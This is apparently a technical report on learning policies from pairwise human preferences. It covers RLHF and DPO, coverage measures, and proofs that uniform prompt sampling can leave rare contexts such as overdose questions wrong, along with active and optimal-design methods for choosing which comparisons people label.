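# Learning from human preferences when some contexts are rarely sampled

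## Learning a policy from comparisons, and what coverage means

Preference learning trains a system on human judgements of which of two outputs is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of large language models apply after pretraining to make a model more helpful and less likely to do harm. They ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out. OpenAI used 40 labellers and more than 100,000 labelled examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that made RLHF popular, according to *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023). Labels cost money, and even that many examples cover only a small part of what users will later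 ask.

### From one label to a policy

A context, written x, is the situation the system must respond to. For a language model, it is the prompt or the conversation so far. A response, a, is what the system does in that context. A label records which of two responses to the same context a person preferred. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of several language models, the question was who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The label is a single bit, so it does not record how strongly the person preferred that answer or why.

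Getting from bits to scores takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response a hidden reward r(x, a) and sets

P(a preferred to a′ in x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, a′)])).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The formula uses only differences within one context, so adding 5 to the reward of every response in that context changes no probability. A label in one context therefore affects reward estimates in another only through whatever the fitted reward function shares between the two.

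In most of the theory, the shared part is a vector of unknown weights θ, and the reward is r(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a), where φ(x, a) is a list of features of the response in its context. The features typically come from the last internal layer of a pretrained language model, which has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B. The feature difference of a comparison is z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′). The chance of each label then depends only on θ·z, and fitting the reward model is logistic regression on z, which picks the θ that makes the T observed labels most likely.

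Real systems differ from the basic model in two ways. First, developers usually train the whole network, so φ changes along with θ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, hold φ fixed to simplify the analysis, and Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023), in *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, call this assumption unrealistic. Second, labellers differ in expertise, attention and values, but the model has one reward function for all of them.

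The policy is the rule that maps contexts to responses. Theorists mostly study the greedy policy, which gives the response with the highest fitted reward. Developers of language models rarely go that far, because a policy that chases an imperfect reward model will exploit its mistakes. They maximise

expected fitted reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy (the model before preference training), KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and τ sets the price of moving. The best policy for this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r(x, a)/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

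A strong penalty limits both the damage from a wrong reward and the gain from a correct one. For example, suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and the first is truly better by 1, but the reward model wrongly scores it worse by 1. With τ = 1, the trained policy picks the better response 27% of the time, compared with 73% under a correct reward model. With a weaker penalty, τ = 0.1, it almost never picks the better response.

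Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the best policy backwards gives

r(x, a) = τ log[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)] + τ log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the rescaling constant for the context. Subtract this expression for two responses to the same context and Z(x) cancels. Put the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the likelihood of each label becomes a function of the policy itself, which one can then train directly. The labels still come from the same contexts as before. In a context that nobody labelled, DPO changes the policy only because the network uses the same weights there as elsewhere.

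### Where the formal problem comes from

The theory grew out of bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees the payoff of that action alone. In 2009, Yue and colleagues introduced the dueling version, in which the learner picks two actions and sees only which one wins. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added context. One of its motivating cases was web search, where an engine can interleave two rankings of results and record how the user responds. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes the protocol, in which the learner observes a random context each round, chooses a pair of actions and sees the outcome of their duel. In the simpler of the 2015 paper's two scenarios, the learner experiments for a fixed number of rounds and then outputs a policy, much as RLHF does.

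Dudík and colleagues also doubted that a single best policy must exist. A population can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every member has consistent preferences. They therefore looked for a randomised policy with at least an even chance of being preferred to any other, which they called a von Neumann winner. The Bradley–Terry model rules out such cycles by assuming that each option has a numerical reward, since numbers are ordered. Most later work made some such assumption to get sharper guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) describes one line of this work, in which Saha (2021) proved a near-optimal guarantee for a finite set of actions and Bengs and colleagues (2022) used linear features to handle very many actions.

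In this early work, the environment determines the context. *Offline Contextual Bayesian Optimization* (Char, Chung and colleagues, 2019) dropped that restriction for the training phase. One of its applications was a tokamak, a machine that confines plasma with magnets for nuclear fusion. The controller has to react to the plasma's state within milliseconds, which leaves no time to experiment on the live machine. In a simulator, an engineer can set the plasma state and try controls on it. The learner can therefore choose its contexts in training but not in deployment. The method uses numerical rewards rather than comparisons.

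Mehta, Neopane and colleagues extended the idea to comparisons. They argued that RLHF has the same two phases, because showing a poor response to a paid labeller does no harm and only the final policy matters. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, then formalized the problem for language models, with prompts as contexts, linear rewards, Bradley–Terry labels and a budget of T comparisons. They noted a restriction that ordinary bandit theory lacks, which is that people only compare responses to the same prompt.

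### Which contexts, and how often

Once the learner may choose contexts, three things that are easy to run together need separate names:

- The sampling distribution is how often people label each context. Das and colleagues report that most practical implementations draw prompts uniformly at random from a pool.
- The deployment distribution, ρ, is how often each context occurs in use. Mehta, Neopane and colleagues remark that developers typically intend the pool to represent it.
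- The weights are how much each context ought to count. Char and colleagues multiply the reward in each context by a number ω(x), which may reflect how likely the context is or how important.

Suppose a developer collects prompts from early testers, and 1 in 10,000 is about drug overdoses. After release, 1 in 1,000 user questions is about overdoses, and the developer would give these questions far more weight than even that share. If the developer samples uniformly from the original pool, only about 1 in 10,000 of the labelled prompts will be about overdoses. In this report, a context is rare if it receives few labels, so overdoses would still be a rare context even if half of all users asked about them.

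Theoretical papers differ in how they treat the mismatch. Zhu and colleagues draw contexts from a fixed distribution and judge the policy on the same one, so the first two items coincide. Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026), in *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, assume that the learner knows the deployment distribution and may sample from a different one. Their example is a clinical trial whose organisers recruit extra patients with a rare disease or a particular genetic marker, but judge the resulting treatment rule on the ordinary patient population.

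### Three sub-optimality gaps

The sub-optimality gap at a context is the true reward of the best response there minus the true reward of the policy's response:

gap(x) = max over a of r(x, a) − r(x, π(x)).

One can average it over the deployment distribution, or take its largest value over all contexts. The difference between the two matters a great deal for rare contexts. No gap is negative, so the contribution of one context to the average, ρ(x)·gap(x), cannot exceed the whole average. If the average gap is at most ε, then

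gap(x) ≤ ε / ρ(x).

Suppose ε = 0.01, which sounds excellent, and the overdose questions, treated here as a single context, have ρ(x) = 0.001. The bound on the gap for these questions is then 10. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 10 means that people would prefer the best response to the policy's response by odds of about 22,000 to 1. The bound is tight, because a policy that has a gap of 10 on overdose questions and is perfect everywhere else has an average gap of exactly 0.01.

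Collecting more labels tightens this bound slowly, because ε, the bound on the average gap, usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels. For a context of frequency 0.001, lowering the bound to the current value of ε means reducing ε by a factor of 1,000, which takes a million times as many labels. That figure is pessimistic where common contexts carry information about rare ones, but we can't tell from the average gap alone whether they do.

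A bound on the worst-context gap applies to every context and therefore to every deployment distribution, so Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues call this gap the stronger notion. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that guarantees on it have so far described only the hardest possible problem and have not adapted to easier ones. They add that the gap depends only on the top choice, so a reward model that finds the best of three responses but swaps the other two has a gap of zero. They aim instead to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in the pool, which suits someone who wants a reliable reward model but is more than a greedy policy needs.

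These choices make headline results hard to compare, since "near-optimal" can refer to any of the following.

| Work | Who picks the contexts during learning | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Dudík and colleagues | The environment | Average outcome of duels against every other policy |
| Char and colleagues | The learner | Reward summed over contexts, with weights ω(x) |
| Zhu and colleagues | A fixed distribution | Average gap on that same distribution |
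| Mehta and colleagues | The learner | Worst-context gap |
| Das and colleagues | The learner | Worst-context gap |
| Brunskill and colleagues | The learner | Average gap in deployment |
| Zhao and Jun | The learner, from a pool of response pairs | Correct preference on every pair |

### What coverage means

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) describes coverage as how the training data cover the test distribution. People measure coverage in at least three ways.

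The simplest way to measure coverage is to count labels per context. If a context makes up a share q of the pool, T random draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)^T. For the overdose questions, with q = 1/10,000 and T = 10,000, this probability is about 0.37, even though the expected number of labels is one. Reducing it below 5% takes about 30,000 draws. One label is also weak evidence. When the true reward difference is 1, a labeller picks the worse response 27% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven labels is still wrong about 5% of the time. Raising the expected number of labels on this context to eleven would take 110,000 random draws.

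Counting treats each context as a separate problem, and Brunskill and colleagues note that the number of labels needed then grows with the number of contexts. For language models that is hopeless, because most prompts never recur word for word. The linear reward model offers a way out by measuring coverage in directions of feature space. Add up the outer products of the labelled feature differences, plus a small regularising term, to get the information matrix

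V = λI + Σ z zᵀ.

The uncertainty width of a comparison z is √(zᵀV⁻¹z), and it is large when the labels reveal little about that comparison.

Suppose there are two features, one for factual accuracy and one for how firmly a response urges the user to call an ambulance. People label 100 comparisons in which the responses differ only in accuracy, so z = (1, 0) each time. With λ = 1, V has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A comparison along the accuracy direction then has a width of 0.10, even in a context nobody has labelled. In the overdose context, the responses differ only in urgency, so z = (0, 1) and the width is still 1, as it was before any labelling. Ten labels there would reduce it to 0.30. Das and colleagues use a similar two-feature construction to prove that random sampling can fail.

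The width matters because it bounds the gap. Suppose the greedy policy picks response b in a context where a is truly best, and let z be the features of a minus those of b. Since the policy picked b, the fitted weights satisfy θ̂·z ≤ 0. The true gap θ·z is therefore at most (θ − θ̂)·z, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds by B × width(z), where B is the estimation error of the weights, measured in the norm defined by V. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error which implies, under regularity conditions, that B grows roughly with the square root of the number of features and stays bounded as labels accumulate. But B tightly limits errors only in directions the labels cover. The fitted weight along the urgency direction can be badly wrong while B stays moderate, and the width of 1 in that direction allows for this error. Brunskill and colleagues state the corresponding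 result for a learner that sees numerical rewards. The average gap is at most a constant times the square root of the average, over deployment contexts, of the largest squared width of any response in each context.

Directions depend on responses as well as contexts. A thousand labels on overdose questions add almost nothing to V if the two responses are nearly identical in each comparison, because z is then close to zero. Labels also add little when one response is almost certain to win. In the more exact version of V that Das and colleagues use, each label counts in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins. A comparison with p = 0.99 therefore counts about one twenty-fifth as much as one with p = 0.5 and the same z.

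The third measure, the density ratio, divides how often a context and response would occur together when a policy is deployed by how often they occur together in the data. Overdose questions are ten times as common in deployment as in the pool, so the ratio for the context alone is 10. Suppose a good policy would urge calling an ambulance in 90% of those cases, but only 3% of the labelled responses to them did so. The ratio for that context and response is then 10 × 30 = 300. Collecting more data by the same procedure would raise the counts and reduce the widths, but the ratio would stay at 300.

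Theorists condense such ratios into one number, the concentrability coefficient. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of when guarantees on learned policies are possible, explains that a large coefficient means more data is needed, however simple the problem is otherwise. If the target policy does things that never appear in the data, the coefficient is infinite, and reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions. The coverage needed also depends on the training method. *The Importance of Online Data* proves that DPO-style training on a fixed dataset needs global coverage (roughly, coverage of whatever any policy might do) to reach the best policy, while methods that generate new responses during training can reach it with partial coverage.

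The measures can give conflicting results for the same context. The unlabelled context whose responses differ only in accuracy has a count of zero and an infinite density ratio, yet its uncertainty width is 0.10. The width can be this small only because it is calculated by assuming linear structure. Steier warns that applying linear guarantees to arbitrary deep-network features can produce misleading confidence. If the features leave out whatever distinguishes the new context, its width will be just as small, and the policy may still be wrong there.

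## The case that random sampling leaves rare contexts wrong

Das and colleagues prove that a policy can do much worse than chance in a direction of feature space that no label covers. In their problem, a learner collects labels for randomly drawn contexts, fits a reward model by maximum likelihood and then picks whichever response the model scores higher. One context differs from all the others in how the features of its two responses compare. With high probability, the learner fails to sample that context and picks the worse response there, and the fitted model gives that response a probability of winning close to 1. To their knowledge, the theorem is the first provable negative result for RLHF with uniformly sampled prompts.

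### The construction

Each of the N contexts has the same two responses, a and a′, and a is better in every context. In each context, two features describe each response, and z is the features of a minus those of a′. In the N − 1 common contexts, z = (1, 0). In the one rare context, z = (−1/2, √3/2). Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is 120°.

The true weights are θ* = α(1/2, √3/2), where α sets the scale of the rewards. This vector lies on the bisector, 60° from each feature difference, so a is better by the same amount everywhere:

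common contexts: θ*·z = α/2

rare context: θ*·z = −α/4 + 3α/4 = α/2.

Suppose the first feature measures how completely a response answers the question, and the second measures how firmly it urges the user to get emergency help. People value both. For ordinary questions, the two responses differ only in completeness. For the overdose question, the better response answers less completely but urges help much more firmly. Labels on ordinary questions show that people like complete answers but contain no information about the second feature.

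### Why maximum likelihood gets the rare context wrong

Suppose all T labels fall on common contexts and favour a. Each label then has likelihood σ(θ₁), where σ is the logistic function and θ₁ is the first weight. The likelihood doesn't depend on the second weight, θ₂. Since the likelihood keeps rising as θ₁ grows, Das and colleagues cap the length of the fitted vector at α, the length of the true one. The best fit under this cap is θ̂ = (α, 0), because any non-zero θ₂ would force θ₁ below α.

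In the common contexts, the fitted reward difference is α, which has the right sign but is twice the true size. In the rare context it is −α/2, which is the true size with the wrong sign, so the greedy policy picks a′ there and loses α/2.

It remains to show that such a set of labels is likely. All T draws miss the rare context with probability (1 − 1/N)^T. Given that, all T labels favour a with probability σ(α/2)^T. Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(N − 1), which makes σ(α/2) equal to 1 − 1/N, so the two events occur together with probability

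(1 − 1/N)^(2T) ≥ 1 − 2T/N.

With N = 1,000 and T = 100, α is 2 log 999, or about 13.8. Each event has a probability of about 0.905, so the failure has a probability of about 0.82. When it happens, the reward model looks like this:

| | The 999 common contexts | The rare context |
|---|---|---|
| True reward difference | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Chance that a person prefers a | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Fitted reward difference | 13.8 | −6.9 |
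| Fitted chance that a person prefers a | 99.9999% | 0.1% |

The rare context is easy for people to judge, and anyone asked about it would give the right answer 99.9% of the time. One such answer would be enough to correct the sign of the fitted difference there. If 99 labels fall on common contexts and one on the rare context, and all 100 favour a, that difference moves from −6.9 to about +4.6.

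### Other ways of fitting the same labels

No other method could reliably do better than maximum likelihood with the same labels. If the second true weight had the opposite sign, so that θ* = α(1/2, −√3/2), labels in the common contexts would have exactly the same distribution, but a′ would be better in the rare context, by α. A learner with no label on the rare context can't tell which of these two problems it faces. It may lose α/2 by picking a′ or α by picking a. Maximum likelihood picks a′, which has the smaller worst-case loss.

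Das and colleagues don't make this argument, but it extends their result beyond the learner they define. To get the rare context right, a learner needs either a label that covers the second feature or outside knowledge about that feature, such as knowing in advance that people approve of sending someone in danger to emergency help.

Neural reward models can show the same reversal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share about helpfulness from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, with the rest about harmlessness. Models trained on only one kind of comparison scored far below chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about the other kind would have scored about 50%, so the lower scores mean that what the model did learn led it to favor the wrong response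 there, as the first weight does in the construction.

The experiment is an extreme case because the researchers withheld one kind of comparison entirely. Including a modest share of the missing kind recovered much of the lost accuracy, and average accuracy over the two kinds rose steeply, especially in larger models. But the smallest share they tried was 10%, or 4,200 comparisons, far more than random sampling would give a rare context.

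### What the theorem needs

The theorem requires the labeling budget T to be well below the number of contexts N. Das and colleagues remark that the problem becomes trivial when T > N, because one could label every context. That is true if the learner chooses its contexts, but random draws can repeat. With N = 1,000, a thousand random draws would still miss the rare context about 37% of the time. For any fixed N, though, the failure disappears as T grows.

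More random labels would end the shortage described in Das and colleagues' theorem, but they would not remove an earlier failure found by Zhu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for some problem with four responses and some sampling distribution, the greedy maximum-likelihood policy has an expected gap of at least 0.1 for any number of labels greater than one.

N is also a poor guide to the size of that shortage, which depends on the share of the pool that covers a direction in feature space. Suppose someone adds nine rewordings of every prompt, with the same features as the original. The pool now has 10,000 contexts, but ten of them share the rare feature difference, and 100 draws still miss all ten about 90% of the time. If 50 of the original 1,000 contexts had shared it, 100 draws would have missed them all less than 1% of the time. In the original example, at least 899 common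 contexts also have no label, and the policy gets them all right.

Besides an uncovered direction, a reversal requires an angle above 90° between the two feature differences, a condition that Das and colleagues state explicitly in their proof sketch (ECML PKDD 2025). If the angle were below 90°, the fitted weights (α, 0) would give the rare context a positive difference, and the policy would be right there without any labels from that context. At exactly 90°, the fitted difference would be zero and the policy would have no basis for choosing. In the example, the better response to the overdose question must therefore be worse on the feature that decides ordinary questions. The theorem proves that such contexts are possible but doesn't establish how common they are.

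### Does the reward scale have to grow?

The choice α = 2 log(N − 1) is the least natural part of the construction. The theorem guarantees a constant gap, but here the gap grows with the number of contexts, from 6.9 for a thousand to 13.8 for a million. People have to be almost unanimous because the proof works only if all T labels agree. If even one common label favours a′, the likelihood peaks at a moderate θ₁. The cap on length then no longer forces θ₂ to be zero, and many values of θ₂ fit equally well.

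The large scale also weakens the comparison with active selection. Das and colleagues give a guarantee for their own algorithm that is proportional to √(κ/T), where κ grows roughly as e^α and is about a million here. With T = 100, the guarantee bounds the gap only at about 200, even before including its constants and logarithms, but no policy could lose more than 6.9 on this problem.

The growing scale turns out to be unnecessary. The following variant is not in the paper, but it takes only a few lines. Fix α = 2, so that a is better by 1 in every context and people prefer it 73% of the time. Labels on common contexts now disagree with each other. Let p̂ be the share that favour a, and add a slight ridge penalty, which pulls all weights towards zero and makes the estimate unique. The fit minimises

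−T[p̂ log σ(θ₁) + (1 − p̂) log(1 − σ(θ₁))] + (μ/2)(θ₁² + θ₂²),

where μ is the strength of the penalty. If no label falls on the rare context, θ₂ appears only in the penalty, so its best value is exactly zero. Setting the derivative with respect to θ₁ to zero gives

T(σ(θ₁) − p̂) + μθ₁ = 0,

and the solution is positive whenever more than half of the labels favour a. As common labels accumulate, p̂ approaches σ(α/2) and the penalty stops mattering, so the estimate tends to (α/2, 0). The common contexts now get exactly the right reward difference. The rare context gets −α/4, which is −0.5 when the truth is +1.

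This version fails more often than the original because failure requires only that most of the labels favour a, which is nearly certain with 100 labels. With N = 1,000 and T = 100, the probability of failure rises from 0.82 to about 0.90, but the loss falls from 6.9 to 1. Extra labels on common contexts don't help, because they only make the estimate of θ₁ more precise.

A KL penalty reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability and τ = 1. The trained policy then picks the better response in the rare context 38% of the time, down from 50% before training. Training on the common contexts therefore made the policy worse in the rare one.

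### The average gap

All these losses occur in one context out of a thousand. If deployment samples the contexts uniformly, the average gap is about 0.007 in the original construction and 0.001 in the version with α = 2. Das and colleagues report a large gap because they measure it at the worst context.

The average gap is this small because there is only one rare context, and real data may contain many. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) analyses classification problems in which each class is a mixture of subpopulations, with a few common ones and a long tail of rare ones. Subpopulations that each appear about once in a dataset can have a substantial total weight, so ignoring them can noticeably raise a learner's average error. The paper also finds little benefit in memorising a single example from an extremely rare subpopulation, which matches the small average gap above.

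The same construction works with many rare contexts. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 contexts are rare, and each has a second feature that no other context shares. Each has an entry of −1/2 on the common feature, and a is again better by 1 in every context. A hundred random draws would miss about 181 of the 200. The fitted model would get all 181 wrong, since its only evidence about them is the weight on the common feature. These errors would add 0.18 to the average gap, 180 times as much as an error on a single rare context.

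### Contexts that share no features

The reversal depends on the contexts sharing features. If each context had its own features, labels from the common contexts would have no effect on the rare one. With two responses per context, each context would have a single reward difference to learn, using only its own labels. Das and colleagues note that giving every context and response its own feature raises the dimension to the number of contexts times the number of responses, which would be 2,000 in the example instead of 2.

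*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studied this case well before RLHF was applied to language models. It covers items with unknown quality scores and noisy comparisons between pairs of them, with the Bradley–Terry model as a special case. In its comparison graph, an edge joins any two items that have been compared. If the graph is not connected, the data can't determine all the scores, because raising every score in one piece by the same amount would not change the probability of any observed comparison.

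In preference learning, an item is a response in a particular context. People compare responses only within a context, so the comparison graph always splits into at least one piece per context. This split is harmless in itself, because a policy never has to choose between answers to different prompts. In a context without labels, however, the two responses are also in separate pieces, so the data contain no information about which is better and the policy's choice between them is a guess.

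Once a context has labels, the accuracy of its estimated reward difference depends on how many it has. If people prefer a with probability p and a context has n labels, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). For a true difference of 1, this is about 0.45 with 25 labels and 0.23 with 100, so halving the error takes four times as many labels in that context. Shah and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood is optimal here up to constant factors. Their proof assumes a limit on the size of the scores, because the worst-case error is infinite without one. With a single label, for example, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated difference grows.

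When N = 1,000 and the true difference is 1 in every context, T = 100 random draws reach about 95 different contexts. If the contexts share no features, the policy guesses in the other 905 and gets half of them wrong. It also errs in about a quarter of the 95, where it usually has only one noisy label. The average gap is about 0.48, compared with 0.001 with the shared features of the earlier construction. Sharing features therefore removes nearly all of the average loss, but when the draws miss the rare context, it raises the probability of an error there from one half to nearly one.

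Random sampling is also wasteful without shared features. A learner that picks its contexts can label each of the 1,000 once with 1,000 labels, while random draws take about 7,500 on average to reach them all. Labelling every context equally often may not be best either, because some contexts are harder than others. Zhao and Jun analyse a problem with d unrelated contexts, in which the reward difference is 1 in every context except the last, where it is a small number ε. Telling which response is better in the last context takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε². A rule that always labels the comparison with the largest uncertainty width spreads its labels over all the contexts and needs on the order of d/ε² in total, while a rule that moves on from settled comparisons needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 labels against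 1,100. Most of the 100,000 would go to contexts that are already settled, and a wrong answer in the last context would lower the reward there by only 0.1.

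## The case for choosing which contexts people label

In the two-feature example, one label on the rare context would have corrected the reward model there, but random sampling usually didn't produce one. Choosing contexts doesn't require knowing in advance which one is rare. The uncertainty width √(zᵀV⁻¹z) depends only on features, so a learner can compute it for every comparison in the pool before anyone has judged them, then request labels where the width is largest.

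### Labelling the widest comparison

Das and colleagues built a method on this rule and called it Active Preference Optimization (APO). The version they run on language models starts from a pool of prompts with a pair of responses each, and repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Compute the width of every comparison in the pool.
2. Send the B widest comparisons to labellers.
3. Update the reward model on their answers.
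4. Add the outer products of the new feature differences to V.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then trains the policy on the final reward model.

On the two-feature example, with λ = 1 and one comparison per round, this rule finds the rare context almost at once. Before any labels, V is the identity matrix and every comparison has a width of 1, so the first choice is arbitrary. Since 999 of the 1,000 contexts are common, it almost certainly falls on one of those. The first diagonal entry of V rises to 2, and the squared widths become

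common contexts: 1/2 = 0.5

rare context: (1/4)/2 + (3/4)/1 = 0.875.

The rule therefore selects the rare context next. After that label, both squared widths are 0.47, and the labels then alternate between the two kinds of context. After 100 labels, 50 on each kind, every comparison in the pool has a width of 0.14. If all 100 labels had been on common contexts, the width would be 0.10 there and still 0.87 in the rare context.

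Fifty labels are enough to identify the better response in the rare context. In the milder version of the example, where people prefer the better response 73% of the time, a majority of 50 labels favours the worse response less than 0.1% of the time. Random sampling with the same budget got the rare context wrong about 90% of the time. The common contexts get half as many labels under APO, but 50 are enough for them too.

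Large batches weaken the rule, because APO computes the widths only once per batch. Suppose the pool contains ten rewordings of the overdose question and the batch size is ten. After a first batch of common contexts, all ten rewordings have the same squared width of 0.77, so they fill the second batch. The first of these labels reduces the squared width to 0.44, while the tenth reduces it only from 0.097 to 0.089. If the pool had other unlabelled directions, most of the ten labels would have been more useful there.

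### Why the rule works, and how well

For their theorem, Das and colleagues analyse a slightly different algorithm. It labels one comparison at a time, chooses the two responses as well as the context, and measures widths with the version of V that weights labels by p(1 − p). The final policy is greedy with respect to the average of all the weight vectors fitted along the way. With high probability, its worst-context gap is at most of the order of

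d√(κ/T),

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The constant κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all comparisons and all weight vectors that the learner considers possible. If reward differences can reach 1, κ is about 5. It rises to 22 for differences of 3 and to 150 for differences of 5.

The proof starts from the first section's result, which bounds the gap by the estimation error times the width of the comparison between the best response and the one the policy picks. APO always labels the widest comparison, so this width can't exceed that of the comparison it labels in the same round. This step fails under random sampling, because the widths of the labelled comparisons can shrink to 0.10 while the width in the rare context stays at 0.87.

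The last step is to show that the widths of the labelled comparisons shrink. Each label multiplies the determinant of V by one plus the squared width of the labelled comparison. In the example, the determinant goes from 1 to 2 and then to 2 × 1.875 = 3.75. If the feature differences have length at most 1 and λ = 1, the determinant is at most (1 + T/d)^d after T labels. The squared widths of all T labelled comparisons therefore add up to at most about d log T, so a typical width is about √(d/T). Multiplying by the estimation error of √d gives d/√T. The bound also includes a factor of √κ because a label may carry as little as 1/κ of the information recorded for it in V.

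The bound contains neither the number of contexts nor the frequency of the rarest one. A context that makes up one millionth of the pool gets the same guarantee as the most common one.

No other way of choosing labels could do much better in the worst case. Das and colleagues prove that every algorithm has an expected gap of at least order d/√T on some problem. In their construction, a response consists of d binary choices, and the true weight on each is either 1/√T or −1/√T. Reversing the sign of one weight barely changes the distribution of T labels, so no method can identify all the signs reliably. The policy gets a constant fraction of the d choices wrong in expectation and loses 1/√T on each. The construction has only one context, so even a perfect choice of contexts would not remove the limit. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of √κ, and Das and colleagues conjecture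 that the lower bound can be raised to match.

These bounds are discouragingly large for language models. With 4,096 features and 100,000 labels, d/√T is about 13, which would be a very large error on the Bradley–Terry scale. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1.7 billion labels, before accounting for constants and κ. The theory can describe real preference data well only if rewards depend on far fewer directions than the network has features, which may be true but isn't established by the theorem.

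### Choosing the labels before anyone answers

APO's practical widths depend on which comparisons people label, but not on what they answer. If the feature map is fixed, all the comparisons can therefore be chosen before any labels are collected. Statisticians call this optimal design, and two criteria are standard. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of V, which minimises the volume of the region where the true weights plausibly lie. A G-optimal design minimises the largest width of any comparison. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the same division of labels among comparisons achieves both.

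In the two-feature example, the optimal design gives half the labels to each direction. With only two directions, the squared width of a comparison is approximately 1/(T × its direction's share of the labels), so under the optimal design it is about 2/T for every context. Under random sampling, the rare direction gets 1/1,000 of the labels on average, so its squared width is about 1,000/T. Random sampling therefore needs about 500 times as many labels to reach the same width in the rare direction.

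In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) turn this into a procedure. It computes a nearly optimal division of labels over all response pairs in the pool, sends the whole list to labellers at once, and fits the reward model once. They consider it unrealistic to wait for each answer before choosing the next comparison, as the theoretical version of APO does. Their bound on the worst-context gap is again of order d/√T up to logarithms, and they prove a matching lower bound, so using earlier answers to choose later comparisons can improve the worst-case rate by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

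Both of their bounds require at least d² labels, which is about 17 million for 4,096 features. κ doesn't appear in their bound because they restrict the features and the true weights to length 1, so no reward difference exceeds 2 and κ is below 10.

Planning also requires the whole pool to be available at the start. Scheid and colleagues prove that if prompts arrive one at a time, in an order an adversary controls, and the learner can only choose which two responses to compare, then no method can guarantee that its worst-context gap shrinks as T grows. For example, if the only overdose question arrives last, the learner can get only one label on it, and that label may well be wrong, however many labels came before.

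### When the winner is already clear

A policy only has to pick the better response, so a comparison with a wide uncertainty range may not need a label if one response is clearly ahead. Two methods use the answers collected so far to avoid labeling such comparisons.

AE-Borda, which Mehta and colleagues published before APO, replaces the reward with the Borda function, the chance that a response beats a uniformly random response to the same context. This turns comparisons into scores for single responses. A method called kernel ridge regression estimates the score of each response and puts a confidence interval around it. In each round, the algorithm then does the following:

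1. For each context, take the highest upper limit of any response and subtract the highest lower limit of any response. The result measures how uncertain the best achievable score is.
2. Pick the context where this difference is largest.
3. In that context, compare the response with the highest upper limit against a random response.

Suppose one context has two responses, with intervals from 0.70 to 0.80 and from 0.10 to 0.60. The second interval is wide, but the first response is better wherever the true scores lie within the intervals, and the uncertainty of the best score is only 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. In another context, the intervals run from 0.20 to 0.90 and from 0.50 to 0.60. The uncertainty there is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, so AE-Borda picks this context and tests its first response. For each context, the final policy gives the response that had the highest lower limit across all rounds.

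With d linear features and T labels, Mehta and colleagues bound the worst-context gap by about L₁·d·log T/√T, where the constant L₁ converts differences in the Borda function into differences in reward. For the more flexible family of smooth functions given by the squared-exponential kernel, the bound instead scales as (log T)^(d+1)/√T. With ten features and 10,000 labels, this is about 400 million, leaving out constants.

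The proof assumes that the Borda function is about as smooth as the reward and belongs to the same family of functions. Das and colleagues object that this is generally false under the Bradley–Terry model. For example, three responses with rewards of 0, 2 and 10 have chances of 0.21, 0.46 and 0.83 of beating a random one of the three (counting a response against itself as a half). The reward rises by 2 and then by 8, while the Borda function rises by 0.25 and then by 0.37, so if the reward is linear in some feature, the Borda function is not linear in that feature. L₁ must also be at least 21 in this example, so large rewards weaken the guarantee here just as they do through κ in APO. However, Mehta and colleagues checked the smoothness assumption numerically on synthetic reward functions and found that the Borda function was almost always smoother than the reward.

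The random opponent also creates a practical problem. A random sequence of tokens is gibberish, so any sensible answer beats it and the label contains almost no information. For language models, Mehta and colleagues therefore drop the Borda function and build on DPO. They estimate uncertainty with dropout, switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the output varies.

Zhao and Jun keep the linear reward model and the width, but compare the width with the reward difference. If the true weights θ were known, their ideal plan would choose the shares of labels to minimise

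the largest value of width(z) / |θ·z| over all comparisons z in the pool.

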